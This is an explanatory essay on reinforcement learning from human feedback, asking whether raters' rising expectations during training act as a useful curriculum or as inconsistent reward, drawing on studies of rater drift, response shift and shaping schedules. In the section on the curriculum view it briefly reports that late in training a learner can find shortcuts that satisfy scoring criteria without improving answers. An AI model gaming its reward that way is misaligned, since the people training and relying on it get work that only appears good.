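# Rising rater expectations during training: useful curriculum or inconsistent reward?

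## What is at stake when raters expect more of a better learner?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a computer system on the judgments of people, called raters, who score its outputs. Training makes the system more likely to produce the kind of output that raters score highly. The method suits tasks such as summarising a long post, where people can recognise good work but cannot write down a formula for it. Companies widely use it to fit large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to human preferences.

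Training of this kind can run for weeks or months, and the outputs usually improve along the way. As raters see better work, they may come to expect more. This could help the learner by setting a harder standard each time it meets the last one, much as a school curriculum does. It could also give the learner contradictory scores, if raters mark down in the tenth week the kind of work they praised in the first.

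### The training loop

A learner's policy is its way of choosing outputs at any given moment. For a language model, the policy is the probability it gives to each possible text in reply to a prompt. The loop begins when the policy produces some outputs, say several summaries of one article, and raters judge them. They can rate each summary, for example from 1 to 5, or rank the summaries against each other. Ranking is the common practice, according to Lambert in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on the method. He adds that the answer that wins a comparison need not be good, since it only has to beat the alternative shown.

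The judgments have to become a reward, the number that the learning algorithm tries to increase. A person can supply the reward directly to a small learner. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) trained a wheeled robot this way in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, with each piece of feedback adjusting the policy as the robot moved. Larger learners need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, and nobody can afford to pay raters to watch all of it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) therefore put a second network, called a reward model, between the rater and the learner. Contractors compared pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. The reward model learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the reward. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what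 the learner did.

The reward model assigns a number r to each output and predicts the rater's choice between outputs A and B from the two numbers:

P(rater prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The prediction depends only on the difference between r(A) and r(B). Adding ten to both doesn't change it, so comparisons alone can't determine how high the scores should be overall. Christiano and colleagues simply normalized their rewards to an average of zero.

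Once the algorithm has updated the policy, raters judge the new outputs and the loop repeats. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI repeated it several times with summaries of Reddit posts, each time training the reward model on all the labels collected so far. Meta did something similar on a larger scale for its Llama 2 chat models. *Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta's researchers collected about 1.4 million comparisons in successive batches and trained five successive versions of the model. They sampled from the newest version because a reward model is most reliable on text like its training data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta again trained each round's reward model on all the preference data available at the time.

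Because of this pooling, a reward model in week ten depends partly on judgments from week one, and its builders normally treat the old and new judgments as evidence about the same thing.

### A change of level and a change of criteria

A rater's standard is what the rater requires of an output before giving it a certain score. Developers try to specify this standard in writing. For example, Stiennon and colleagues told their raters to give a summary at most 5 out of 7 for accuracy if it stated anything absent from the original post. But for overall quality, the same instructions let raters weigh any other aspect they felt was important, so raters can easily add a new expectation there.

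Suppose a clear, accurate summary that cites no sources earns 4 out of 5 in week one. In week ten the same summary earns 2, because raters now expect sources. We can tell what kind of change this is only by comparing it with a second summary, which is clumsier but cites its sources and earned 3 in week one.

| | Week one | Week ten, after a change of level | Week ten, after a change of criteria |
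|---|---|---|---|
| Clear summary, no sources | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Clumsier summary, sources cited | 3 | 1 | 3 |

In a change of level, the rater demands more of the same qualities, so every output scores lower by about the same amount and the better summary stays better. In a change of criteria, the rater starts to value different qualities or weighs the old ones differently, and the order can change. The new demand for sources is a change of criteria, as the last column shows. But either kind of change could lower the clear summary's score from 4 to 2, so nobody could tell from that score alone which had happened. Looking at more summaries wouldn't help if none of them cited sources, because each would lose the same two points. The difference appears only once the learner produces a summary that cites sources.

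Real cases seldom fit the table exactly. *Who Drifted* (2026), a paper on automated scoring, reports an experiment close to a pure change of level. The experimenters kept the same language model as scorer and the same 0 to 4 scale, but rewrote the instructions so that the model should reserve 4 for flawless work and choose the lower score when unsure between two. They also told it to penalise every error it noticed, which could reorder some answers, because an answer with many small errors would lose more than an answer with one.

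In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine industry practitioners grade a language model's outputs and found that grading changed the practitioners' criteria. Five wanted to add criteria after seeing a new kind of bad output. Two at first failed any output that listed something other than a proper noun, but later wanted to accept outputs in which most entries were proper nouns. Their standard became more lenient, so raters' standards don't always rise when they change. With nine participants, the study can show that criteria can change during grading, but not how often they do.

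Researchers who study questionnaires drew the same distinction decades earlier. As *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* recounts, Golembiewski, who was working on organisational change, separated a recalibrated scale from a redefined concept in 1976. Three years later, Howard and colleagues studied a course meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, yet in interviews they called the course beneficial. Howard proposed that the course had changed what they counted as dogmatism. Health researchers now call this response shift. *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* divides it into recalibration, which corresponds to a change of level, and two kinds of change of criteria: reweighting the parts or redefining the whole.

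Feedback can also fall without any change in what the rater thinks is good, if the rater responds to improvement instead of quality. Such feedback follows the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than what the current policy would achieve on average in the same situation. While the learner's summaries average 3, one worth 4 has an advantage of +1. Once they average 4.5, the same summary has an advantage of −0.5. MacGlashan and colleagues argue that human feedback often behaves like this. Since the average is the same for every summary of the article, a rise in it lowers the feedback on all of them equally, so the effect has the form of a change of level.

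### The two views

The curriculum view starts from the observation that a learner stops learning from a fixed standard once it meets it. Many current algorithms learn by comparing several outputs for the same prompt. The one used in *EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the group's average from each answer's score and divides by the group's spread. If eight summaries all earn 5, each one's difference from the average is zero and the policy learns nothing from the scores, which is called saturation. Eight summaries that all earn 1 are just as uninformative, so Ding and colleagues fault fixed criteria as too strict for a beginner and too easy for an advanced learner. They also warn that late in training the learner can find shortcuts that satisfy the criteria without improving the answer.

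Their criteria take the form of a rubric, a list of weighted items, and an answer's score is the total weight of the items it satisfies as a share of the maximum. *RARE* (2026) tracks how quickly such items stop distinguishing between a learner's answers. The learner wrote scripts in groups of eight, and the experimenters counted the original criteria that had at some point given all eight full credit. The count rose throughout training, and faster towards the end. Because a criterion stayed in the count after one such occasion, the count could never fall, and it tells us more about when criteria first stop being useful than about how long they stay useless. The result still fits the argument that a learner whose summaries are all clear has little more to gain from raters who reward clarity, while a demand for sources gives it something to work on. Animal trainers have long used a similar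 idea, called shaping, in which they reward successively closer approximations to the behaviour they eventually want.

On the consistency view, a score is usable as a reward only if it means the same thing throughout training. According to MacGlashan and colleagues, ordinary reinforcement learning can treat feedback as a reward if the feedback is stationary, meaning that the rule behind it does not change over time, and if the trainer intends the learner to maximise it. The demand for sources violates the first condition. A 4 meant "clear and accurate" in week one but means "clear, accurate and sourced" in week ten, so a learner that adds up or averages these scores is combining ratings made to different standards.

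Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, point out that the usual method assumes a fixed probability that people prefer one answer to another, with disagreement as noise around it. When raters judge under differing conditions, a reward model trained on their pooled labels fits the average of their preferences instead. Suppose 80% of raters prefer the clear summary to the sourced one in week one, and 30% do in week ten. With equal numbers of labels from each week, the pooled figure is 55%. The reward model would learn that the two summaries are nearly equal, which the raters believed in neither week. Discarding the old labels avoids this averaging, but the policy will have spent the early weeks learning to write summaries that raters later mark down.

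Practitioners already had to allow for changing rewards, since the reward model changes each time it learns from new labels. Christiano and colleagues chose their learning algorithms partly for robustness to such changes, and Meta's researchers write in *Llama 2* that PPO, a widely used algorithm, can be sensitive to shifts in the reward distribution.

I think much of the disagreement arises because the two views are about different comparisons. The curriculum view concerns outputs that raters judge at the same time, whose scores must differ for the model to learn anything from them, while the consistency view concerns outputs that they judge weeks apart, whose scores must agree. Holding raters to their first standard can also lead them to give grades they don't believe. One of Shankar's participants twice gave a bad grade to an output he did not think was bad, purely to stay consistent with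 his earlier grades.

### Strict raters, tired raters and close calls

Falling scores are weak evidence that a rater's standard has risen, which has to be established before the rise can be credited or blamed for anything. A rater who has become stricter will give a summary from week one a lower score on seeing it again, but a tired rater may do the same. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists fatigue among the things that human judgments vary with, and MacGlashan and colleagues raise it as an alternative explanation for their finding that trainers give less feedback as a session goes on. The natural test is to let the rater rest. If the score recovers after a break, the drop had little to do with the learner's progress.

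Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk think strain on raters could do lasting damage to the data. Errors from raters' bad days average out over many labels if those days fall at random, but not if poor working conditions push a whole workforce in the same direction for months. Checking whether raters agree with each other would not reveal such a shared shift. They have a plan for testing this hypothesis but have not measured the effect, and most of the public evidence on strain that they cite comes from content moderation and safety labelling, with much less on the ranking of ordinary answers.

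Comparisons also get harder when both outputs are good. As the *Llama 2* models improved over successive batches, raters more often answered that one reply was only negligibly better or that they were unsure. Stiennon and colleagues found that raters and researchers agreed about 85% of the time for the most proficient raters on the easiest comparisons, and about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest, which were between two summaries from the same trained policy. Guessing would give 50%. Such hesitation and disagreement can grow even if no rater's standard changes. Harder tasks have a similar effect on scores. Meta made its prompts more complex as Llama 3 improved, which is a curriculum of tasks and not a change in what raters require of an answer.

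To separate these causes, a developer needs an anchor, an output or ranking that stays fixed through training and can be used to check the raters. Stiennon and colleagues included one in most of their batches by asking raters to compare an early model's summaries with summaries written by people, and they tracked how often raters preferred each kind. A drift in that proportion would have suggested a change in the raters, but they found little. If raters had become stricter with both kinds of summary by the same amount, the proportion would have stayed the same, so comparisons can reveal a change in raters' criteria but not a uniform change in strictness. To detect a uniform change, raters would have to score the old summaries again.

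The first question is whether raters become stricter as outputs improve, once fatigue and close calls are accounted for, and whether they raise the level they require or change their criteria. The next is whether a learner improves more under a rising standard than under a fixed one. Some changes in the standard may never affect the policy, because much of the training process works on differences between scores, and it matters which ones do. When raters mark down the summary without sources in week ten, it also matters whether the learner loses something it still needs or only a habit it should have outgrown. Developers building evaluators that adapt during training have begun to produce results on some of these questions, and they have had to decide what to keep fixed while the rest changes.

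## Do raters become stricter as outputs improve?

In short experiments, people often judge the same thing more harshly once they have got used to something better. It is much less clear whether professional raters do this over weeks of training. Most of the evidence comes from virtual dogs, coloured dots and synthetic voices, and some of it suggests that people become more lenient. Some experiments also ask people to judge only one quality, such as how blue a dot is, so they can detect a change in how strict people are but not in which criteria they use.

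### A passable dog after a bad one

MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether a trainer's feedback depends on how the learner has been behaving. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them to train a virtual dog to cross a grid to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on any green squares. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green, an "alright" dog avoided it but took a longer route than necessary, and a "good" dog took the shortest route around it. The experimenters showed participants examples of all three and told them which kind they had.

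Each participant then watched the dog cross the grid three times and used a slider to give feedback after every step. The slider's labels ranged from scolding and a mild electric shock to praise and treats, and the experimenters coded the answers from −50 to 50, with 0 for doing nothing. The feedback had no effect on the dog, because the experimenters had programmed all its moves. On the first two crossings it behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the participant's group. On the third crossing every dog took the passable route, so all participants judged the same first step, and the groups differed only in what they had seen and heard about the dog before.

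| Dog's behaviour on the first two crossings | Mean score for the first step of the third | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 |
| Passable | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

On average, participants rewarded the step if the dog had been bad and punished it otherwise. The "bad" group differed reliably from each of the other two (p < 0.01 after correction for multiple comparisons), but the "passable" and "good" groups did not differ reliably from each other. Opinions varied even in the "bad" group, where the mean is well below the median, which suggests that some participants punished the step hard enough to lower the average.

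The "passable" group gave the lowest mean score, although the gap between it and the "good" group could easily be chance. If trainers raised their standard with every improvement in the dog, the "good" group should have been the harshest. A simpler rule, that trainers reward an improvement and punish anything else, fits the data about as well. The advantage fits only roughly, because a dog that repeats its usual passable route has an advantage of zero, yet its trainers gave it −18.3. Perhaps they expected it to have learned from two rounds of feedback and were annoyed that it hadn't.

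The experiment shows that feedback depends on past behaviour, but it doesn't show that trainers' standards rise gradually as the dog improves. No participant trained a dog that went from bad to passable to good. Participants were also told in advance how good their dog was, which may have shaped their expectations as much as the two crossings did. Because the comparison covers only a single step, we can't tell whether a trainer who had become harsher would also have changed how they ranked two different routes.

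### Why trainers give less feedback over time

Trainers also tend to give less feedback as the learner improves. MacGlashan and colleagues cite three earlier studies that observed this (Isbell et al., 2001; Knox et al., 2012; Ho et al., 2015). In the 2001 study, a software agent learned how to behave in an online chat room from users' reactions, and the dwindling feedback made learning harder.

A trainer who praises improvement would gradually stop giving praise. Once a dog always takes the best route, taking it again is no better than usual, so the advantage of that action falls to zero and the trainer has no improvement to praise. MacGlashan and colleagues call this strategy diminishing returns and consider it useful because it saves the trainer work and removes the need to declare training over.

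Fatigue or boredom would produce the same decline. We could tell the explanations apart by letting the trainer rest, or by watching how they respond when the learner makes a new mistake. A trainer who had gone quiet because the learner was doing well should start reacting again, whereas a tired trainer might let the mistake pass. Fatigue is a poor explanation for the difference between the three groups in the dog experiment, because all participants scored every step and had watched only two short crossings before the step that mattered.

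Tapering praise is also a weaker change than growing stricter. A trainer who stops praising a familiar action moves its score towards zero, while a stricter trainer may push the score below zero, which a learner that treats feedback as a reward would experience as punishment.

### When faults become rare

As a policy improves, bad outputs become rarer, and that alone may change what raters count as bad. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) found such an effect in seven studies. In the first, 21 students looked at 1,000 dots, one at a time, and decided whether each was blue. The colours ranged from very purple to very blue. For one group, the dots came equally often from the purple and blue halves of this range throughout. For the other, the share from the blue half began to fall after 200 dots and eventually reached 6%. As blue dots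 became rare, the second group started to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The first group's judgments barely changed.

The effect persisted when the experimenters warned participants that blue dots would become rarer, and when the share of blue dots fell abruptly. In another version, they told some participants to answer consistently and offered some of those a chance at a $10 bonus for doing so. The shift was smaller with the bonus than with no instruction, but it did not disappear. Among people who received only the instruction, it was, if anything, larger than with no instruction. This suggests that developers may struggle to hold raters to a standard by asking them to be consistent.

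Levari and colleagues found the same pattern with more complicated judgments. When threatening faces became rare, participants saw threats in faces they had earlier judged harmless. In the study closest to rating text, participants played members of a research ethics board and read 240 proposals. As unethical proposals became rarer, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

Raters of a language model could easily do something similar. If the model stops inventing facts in its summaries, a rater may start to mark down a loose paraphrase that would have passed as accurate in the first week. Conversely, when the experimenters made blue dots more common over time, participants called fewer of the borderline dots blue. A developer who makes faults common again by moving to harder prompts might therefore find that raters become more lenient.

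All of these results look like a change in threshold. Participants still called a bluer dot blue more often than a purpler one, and mainly the dots near the middle changed category. We would expect this if people lowered their threshold on a yes-or-no question, since they were already calling the obviously blue dots blue. However, the dots varied in only one respect, so participants had no second quality to start caring about. Research proposals differ in many ways, but Levari and colleagues arranged them on a single scale of ethicality, using other people's ratings. In that analysis, a participant who had begun to care more about consent and less about physical risk might have looked stricter or more lenient overall.

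The opposite effect is also well established. In a simulated baggage check by Wolfe and colleagues (2007), people missed many more guns and knives when the share of bags containing one fell from 50% to 2%. They had become less willing to call a doubtful shape a weapon. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) tried to reconcile the two findings in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*. Participants judged 600 dots with feedback on whether each answer was right, and another 600 without feedback. In both conditions, the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10% after the first 200.

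Without feedback, the 51 participants in the analysis called more of the ambiguous dots blue once blue became rare. With feedback, they called fewer blue. Their ability to tell the colours apart hardly changed in either condition, so the change was in their threshold for answering "blue". Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice only how rarely they are answering "blue" and compensate by answering it more often, while people with feedback notice that more and more of their mistakes are false alarms and hold back. A second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes, gave similar results except in participants who did the feedback condition first, who stayed cautious afterwards and did not widen the category.

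Whether raters become stricter or more lenient may therefore depend on how their employer supervises them. People who compare summaries often have no answer key, so they seem more likely to broaden their idea of what counts as a fault. But if a developer checks raters' work against expert labels and tells them each time they flag a fault that the experts didn't see, they may become more reluctant to flag anything as faults become rare. This extrapolates from experiments with dots and shapes, in which nobody was rating a learner's work.

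### Old voices beside new ones

Speech synthesis is a closer parallel to a training run, because the technology improved over many years and researchers kept the old recordings. Listeners score how natural a voice sounds from 1 to 5, and the average is its mean opinion score. In *Back to the Future*, Le Maguer, King and Harte (2022) took the best example of each older technology from the 2013 Blizzard Challenge, a regular contest for text-to-speech systems. They had listeners rate these systems alongside four modern ones based on neural networks. The older systems scored a full point lower than they had in 2013, a quarter of the scale's range.

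Le Maguer and colleagues conclude that a mean opinion score is relative and that researchers should generally not report it as an absolute value. The drop in the older systems' scores is clear evidence that the level moved, but it doesn't by itself show whether the ranking of those systems also changed.

*How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?* (Cooper and Yamagishi, 2021) provides better evidence on the order of systems. Cooper and Yamagishi gathered samples from 187 sources, including some natural speech, mostly from contests held between 2008 and 2020, and put them into one large test with 304 listeners. They then compared each system's new score with its original one, contest by contest. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical, lay between 0.89 and 0.98. The scores themselves changed much more for some sets of systems than for others.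 The typical gap between old and new scores was 0.09 points for one set of recent systems and 0.77 points for the Voice Conversion Challenge of 2018, where the rank correlation was still 0.91.

In this test, the scores changed, sometimes a lot, but the ranking of the systems stayed mostly the same. Cooper and Yamagishi attribute the changes to context, because the best and worst voices in a test affect how listeners use the scale. However, their measure ignores whether scores rose or fell, so it doesn't confirm that old systems in particular lost points.

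The order of individual recordings was less stable than the order of systems, and rank correlations for recordings fell to between 0.53 and 0.87. Some of this is noise, because far fewer people rated each recording than each system. The instability still matters for training, which relies on judgments of individual outputs. Raters could consistently rank good systems above bad ones while changing the order of many outputs of intermediate quality.

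Neither speech study can show that a particular person became stricter. The native Japanese speakers Cooper and Yamagishi recruited for their test were not the people who had scored the original contests. Hearing an old voice next to a new one is also different from remembering the new one later. In week ten, a rater normally sees only week-ten summaries, so the contrast can make that rater stricter only if the memory of earlier work carries over between sessions. The dog experiment suggests that expectations can carry over for a few minutes, but that is not evidence that they last for weeks.

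### Criteria that form during grading

The practitioners Shankar and colleagues observed changed their criteria while judging outputs that could be good or bad in several ways. Their task was to check a language model's lists of the people, companies and other entities named in tweets. One participant noticed that some lists included "#Nike" and others just "Nike", and had to decide whether the second was acceptable. Another wanted the model to ignore names in hashtags, while a third accepted the name as long as the symbol was removed. The participants hadn't needed an opinion on hashtags until they saw the outputs. As one of them put it, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

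Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they discover many of them by grading, so they can't write a complete list beforehand. A new criterion can reverse a grader's ranking of two outputs. For example, a grader may prefer a list of names that includes Nike, taken from a hashtag, over one that omits it, then switch after deciding that names from hashtags don't count.

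The participants' criteria changed because they saw more outputs. The outputs didn't improve, because the model wasn't being trained during the study and participants graded a sample from a single set of 100, in some cases for about ten minutes. Raters in a training run see both more and better outputs, so a new criterion that appears in week three might have appeared even if the model hadn't improved.

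Some of this drift may be limited to the start of a job. One participant thought the software should make everyone look at 20 examples before choosing criteria, which would make sense if most surprises come early. In that case, raters' criteria might settle before the policy had changed much. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would solve the problem, because participants were adapting their criteria to the particular outputs they saw. They compare this with teachers who revise a marking scheme as they read more students' work. If they are right, raters will keep having reasons to revise their criteria as long as the policy produces new kinds of output, but the study's sessions were too short to test this.

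### The same people, months later

Few studies have the same people score the same things again after a long gap. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) did this with experts who had scored business proposals on qualities such as technical validity, innovativeness and market size. About three months later, the experts gave the same score in 37.5% of the repeated cases, a score one point lower in 25%, and a score one point higher in 37.5%. Scores rose by an eighth of a point on average, so the experts had not become stricter.

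This result is weak evidence. Lin and colleagues don't report how many cases the experts repeated, and the percentages are consistent with as few as eight. The experts also didn't see steadily better proposals during the three months. The result does show how unstable an expert's score can be even when nothing is pushing it in a particular direction. If we looked only at the quarter of scores that fell, we might wrongly conclude that the experts had become stricter.

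Average ratings can also shift because individual raters are inconsistent. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that raters often have no settled preference and construct one on the spot, especially on questions of value. They cite Converse (1964), who found that people asked the same political questions months apart often gave answers that were close to random. In two datasets of human judgments used for training language models, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the inconsistency was biased, so it does not cancel out when ratings are averaged. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The average standard could therefore change when some raters leave a long project and others join, even if no individual has become stricter.

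Asking raters whether their standard has changed is unlikely to be reliable, because people are bad at keeping track of their own judgments. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose the better of two AI responses and then explain the choice. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the rejected response and described it as the chosen one. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and some wrote justifications for the response they had just rejected. People who miss a reversal within moments are unlikely to notice that they are marking accuracy a little more strictly than they did two months ago.

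Raters' written accounts of their standards can also be unreliable. Lin and colleagues edited a language model to imitate each of nine experts, first using only the expert's background and then adding the expert's own description of how they scored. Adding the description made the imitation less accurate for seven of the nine. The researchers suspect that experts rely partly on knowledge they can't put into words, and that some of the descriptions, collected after the scoring, were rationalisations. A rater's stated criteria and actual scores could therefore change independently.

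None of these studies follows the same raters through a training run. The check that Stiennon and colleagues built into their summarisation project comes closest, but it could not have detected a uniform rise in strictness. Old training data are unlikely to provide the missing evidence. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that datasets often record when a rater made a judgment but don't reliably identify the rater. Information about workload, breaks and what else the rater had seen is usually missing. The audit they propose could look for traces of strained raters in the answers of publicly available models, but it would not measure how any rater's standard changes over time.

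A direct test would need two groups of raters who work for the same length of time, one with a learner that improves and one with a learner that does not change. In later sessions, both groups would rescore some of the early outputs without being told which ones were repeats. If only the first group gave them lower scores than before, the learner's improvement would be the likely cause. A similar drop in both groups would point to fatigue or experience. The repeated outputs would also have to differ in several qualities, so that a change in the raters' criteria could be detected.

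## How can a rising standard help a learner?

A developer can raise the standard on purpose, whether or not raters become stricter on their own. The main reason to do so is that once nearly every output passes, the scores hardly distinguish one output from another. Animal trainers and designers of game-playing programs faced this problem long ago and settled on similar rules for moving the pass mark. Economists are less enthusiastic, having studied what happens when employers keep raising the targets of people who do well.

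### The arithmetic of saturation

Suppose raters score each summary 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail, and a share p of the policy's summaries pass. The variance of the scores, which measures how much they differ across summaries, is p(1 − p). It peaks at 0.25 when half the summaries pass. At a 95% pass rate, it is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, less than a fifth of the peak.

The effect on training is easiest to see in GRPO, a common algorithm that measures each answer against its group's average and spread. The policy learns nothing from a group if all its summaries pass or all fail. If a group has eight independent summaries, each with probability p of passing, the chance of this is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸.

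| Pass rate | Variance of the score | Uniform groups of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0475 | 66% |
| 20% | 0.16 | 17% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.8% |
| 80% | 0.16 | 17% |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 66% |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 92% |

So at a pass rate of 95%, about two in three groups are wasted. *DRIFT* (2026) uses the same formula to decide which problems a language model should train on at full strength. Between pass rates of 20% and 80%, at least 83.2% of groups contain both right and wrong answers.

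At a high pass rate, the remaining mixed groups mainly help the policy avoid failures. With seven passes and one failure, GRPO gives the failure an advantage of about −2.6 and each pass about +0.4. This pushes the policy firmly away from the failed summary but gives the other seven equal credit, including any that barely passed. Dividing by the spread of the group's rewards makes up for some of the lost signal. As *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains, the division gives extra weight to prompts that the policy nearly always or almost never gets right. In a simple model with large groups, the paper's formulas imply that the average push towards passing at a 95% pass rate is 44% of the push at 50%, compared with 19% without the division.

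A longer scale has the same problem near its ends. *SCOPE* (2026), which describes a system that trains on tasks of adjustable difficulty, points out that the variance of a score between 0 and 1 with an average of μ can't exceed μ(1 − μ). The system therefore favours tasks with an average score near one half and filters out those with averages below 0.2 or above 0.8.

Saturation also occurs in practice. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a system for training language models with reinforcement learning, reports that the number of prompts with only correct answers kept growing during training. The system discards uniform groups and keeps sampling until it has filled the batch with mixed ones. This change let it reach the same performance faster, but it requires extra sampling. Finding a mixed group takes about three groups on average at a pass rate of 95%, and about thirteen at 99%. *Learning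 from Hard Prompts* (2026) adds that this filter makes poor use of rare correct answers to hard prompts, and proposes giving those answers a larger advantage. With either remedy, the policy still can't learn the difference between an adequate summary and an excellent one, because both pass.

A higher pass mark can separate summaries that would all pass under the old one. Suppose the quality of the summaries follows a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and raters pass anything above 50. Half the summaries pass. After some training the average reaches 66.5, and 95% pass. If raters then raise the mark to 66.5, half pass again, and the share of groups in which every summary gets the same rating drops from 66% to under 1%. The policy now learns to write more like the better half of its summaries, whereas under the old mark it could learn only to avoid the worst twentieth.

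If raters had instead set a demanding mark from the start and never moved it, the beginner would rarely have passed. With a mark of 66.5, only 5% of the first summaries would have passed. Two-thirds of the groups would have contained only failures, rising to about 99% with a mark of 80.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) examines training a small language model only on 190 mathematics problems that it had either always solved or never solved in 512 attempts. The advantages vanished, and the model was influenced mainly by a penalty for straying from its original behaviour. For problems the model never solved, this penalty keeps it close to the behaviour that was failing.

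### Shaping by percentile

Animal trainers face the beginner's problem whenever they want a behaviour that the animal never produces by chance. They solve it by shaping the behaviour in steps. A trainer who wants a pigeon to peck one end of a panel might first reward any peck near the middle, then only pecks a little closer to that end, and so on. Each step relies on behaviour that the previous step made common. The hard part is deciding when to ask for more, which trainers have often done by feel.

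Galbicka (1994), in *Shaping in the 21st century*, recommended the percentile schedule, a formal rule that laboratories had by then used for two decades. Under this rule, the trainer rewards a response if it beats a set share of the learner's own recent responses. Galbicka argued that this would make training more consistent across trainers and learners while still basing the criterion on what each individual could do.

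To apply the rule, the trainer keeps a record of the last m responses and rewards a new one if it beats at least k of them. A trainer who wants to reward a share w of all responses sets

k = (m + 1)(1 − w)

The formula works because a new response from a learner who isn't changing is equally likely to take any of the m + 1 places in the ranking. If the learner is improving, a larger share of responses than planned will earn a reward.

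For example, a teacher wants a pupil to work for longer without a break. The teacher remembers the pupil's last four stretches of work and aims to reward 40% of stretches, so k = 5 × 0.6 = 3. A new stretch earns a reward only if it is longer than at least three of the last four.

| Last four stretches (minutes) | Mark to beat | New stretch | Reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 14, 9, 12 | 12 | 13 | Yes |
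| 14, 9, 12, 13 | 13 | 11 | No |
| 9, 12, 13, 11 | 12 | 15 | Yes |
| 12, 13, 11, 15 | 13 | 16 | Yes |
| 13, 11, 15, 16 | 15 | 13 | No |

The standard rose during training, so a 13-minute stretch earned a reward at the start but nothing at the end. It fell once, when a 14-minute stretch dropped out of the record and an 11-minute one replaced it. A pupil who has a bad week will therefore soon face a lower standard. Human raters may not lower their standards as readily, since someone used to good work could keep expecting it after the learner gets worse.

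When the record is only four responses long, a single unusual one can move the mark a long way. Athens, Vollmer and St Peter Pipkin (2007), in *Shaping academic task engagement with percentile schedules*, used the rule to lengthen the time four students spent engaged in schoolwork. They varied the length of the record and found that the rule worked best with a relatively long one of 20 observations. However, with a long record, the mark takes longer to catch up with a learner who improves quickly.

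The percentile rule also lets researchers study a rising demand separately from falling rewards. Normally, a learner meets a stricter criterion less often and so earns fewer rewards. Machado (1989), in *Operant conditioning of behavioral variability using a percentile reinforcement schedule*, trained pigeons to vary their behaviour. The birds made sequences of four pecks on two keys, and a sequence could earn a reward only if it differed from the last N sequences. The schedule kept adjusting N to each bird's recent behaviour so that the same share of sequences would qualify throughout, which let Machado demand more variety without making rewards scarcer.

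Some teachers use a simpler moving target, the learner's personal best. *K-Schedules Meet Precision Measurement*, a paper on a teaching method for building speed at a skill, warns that this leads to very few rewards unless teachers make exceptions. If a learner's results vary but don't improve, the chance that the twentieth result is the best so far is 1 in 20, and 100 attempts yield about five personal bests. If a rater praised only the best summary so far, the policy would soon have as little to learn from as a beginner facing an impossible standard.

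### How fast should the criterion move?

The experiments give little support to the idea that small, slow steps work best. In *Shaping the location of a pigeon's peck*, Eckerman, Hienz and colleagues (1980) rewarded pigeons for pecking at particular places on a ten-inch-wide strip and moved those places back and forth. Every step size they tried, from half an inch to three inches, shifted the birds' pecking, and larger steps shifted it further. Moving the rewarded location quickly worked about as well as moving it slowly.

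*Empirically validating a computational model of automatic behavior shaping* (2025) found that participants learned best when the standard rose quickly at first and slowly later. A computer rewarded mouse clicks within a window that narrowed towards a target circle. Narrowing the window at a steady rate came second, and starting slowly came last. In most trials, though, participants eventually put every click inside the target, so a slow start may have delayed learning more than it limited what they finally learned. In the computer simulation that the experiment was meant to check, a fast start was best early on and a steady rate did better later.

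In these tasks, a pigeon can already peck anywhere on the strip and a person can already click anywhere on a screen, so the learner only has to discover where the rewards are. Summarising is harder. A policy that has never cited a source correctly might not produce any examples for raters to reward if they suddenly require correct citations. I think the experiments support raising a criterion quickly as long as some of the learner's current outputs still meet it. They don't show what happens when none do, though the arithmetic of uniform groups suggests that learning would stop.

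### What human trainers do

Trainers can change their standard without using a formula. MacGlashan and colleagues describe three strategies they consider useful, and in each one the feedback depends on the learner's current behaviour.

The simplest way a rising standard can help is through diminishing returns, where the trainer gradually gives less praise, leaving more of the feedback for behaviour that still needs work. With differential feedback, the trainer varies the strength of praise or criticism according to how much the behaviour has improved or worsened. Two small corrections and one large reward can show the learner which change matters most. In policy shaping, the trainer rewards an imperfect action because it improves on what the learner was doing, then punishes that same action once the learner does something better.

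The virtual dog from their experiment shows why policy shaping can help. If the dog always walks through the forbidden green squares, a trainer who praises only the shortest safe route might wait a long time for the dog to find it. If the trainer also praises a safe detour, the dog can start learning at once. When the detour has become a habit, the trainer can start criticising it to encourage the shorter route. MacGlashan and colleagues argue that policy shaping always gives a learner a direction to follow, even when there are far too many possible behaviours to search through.

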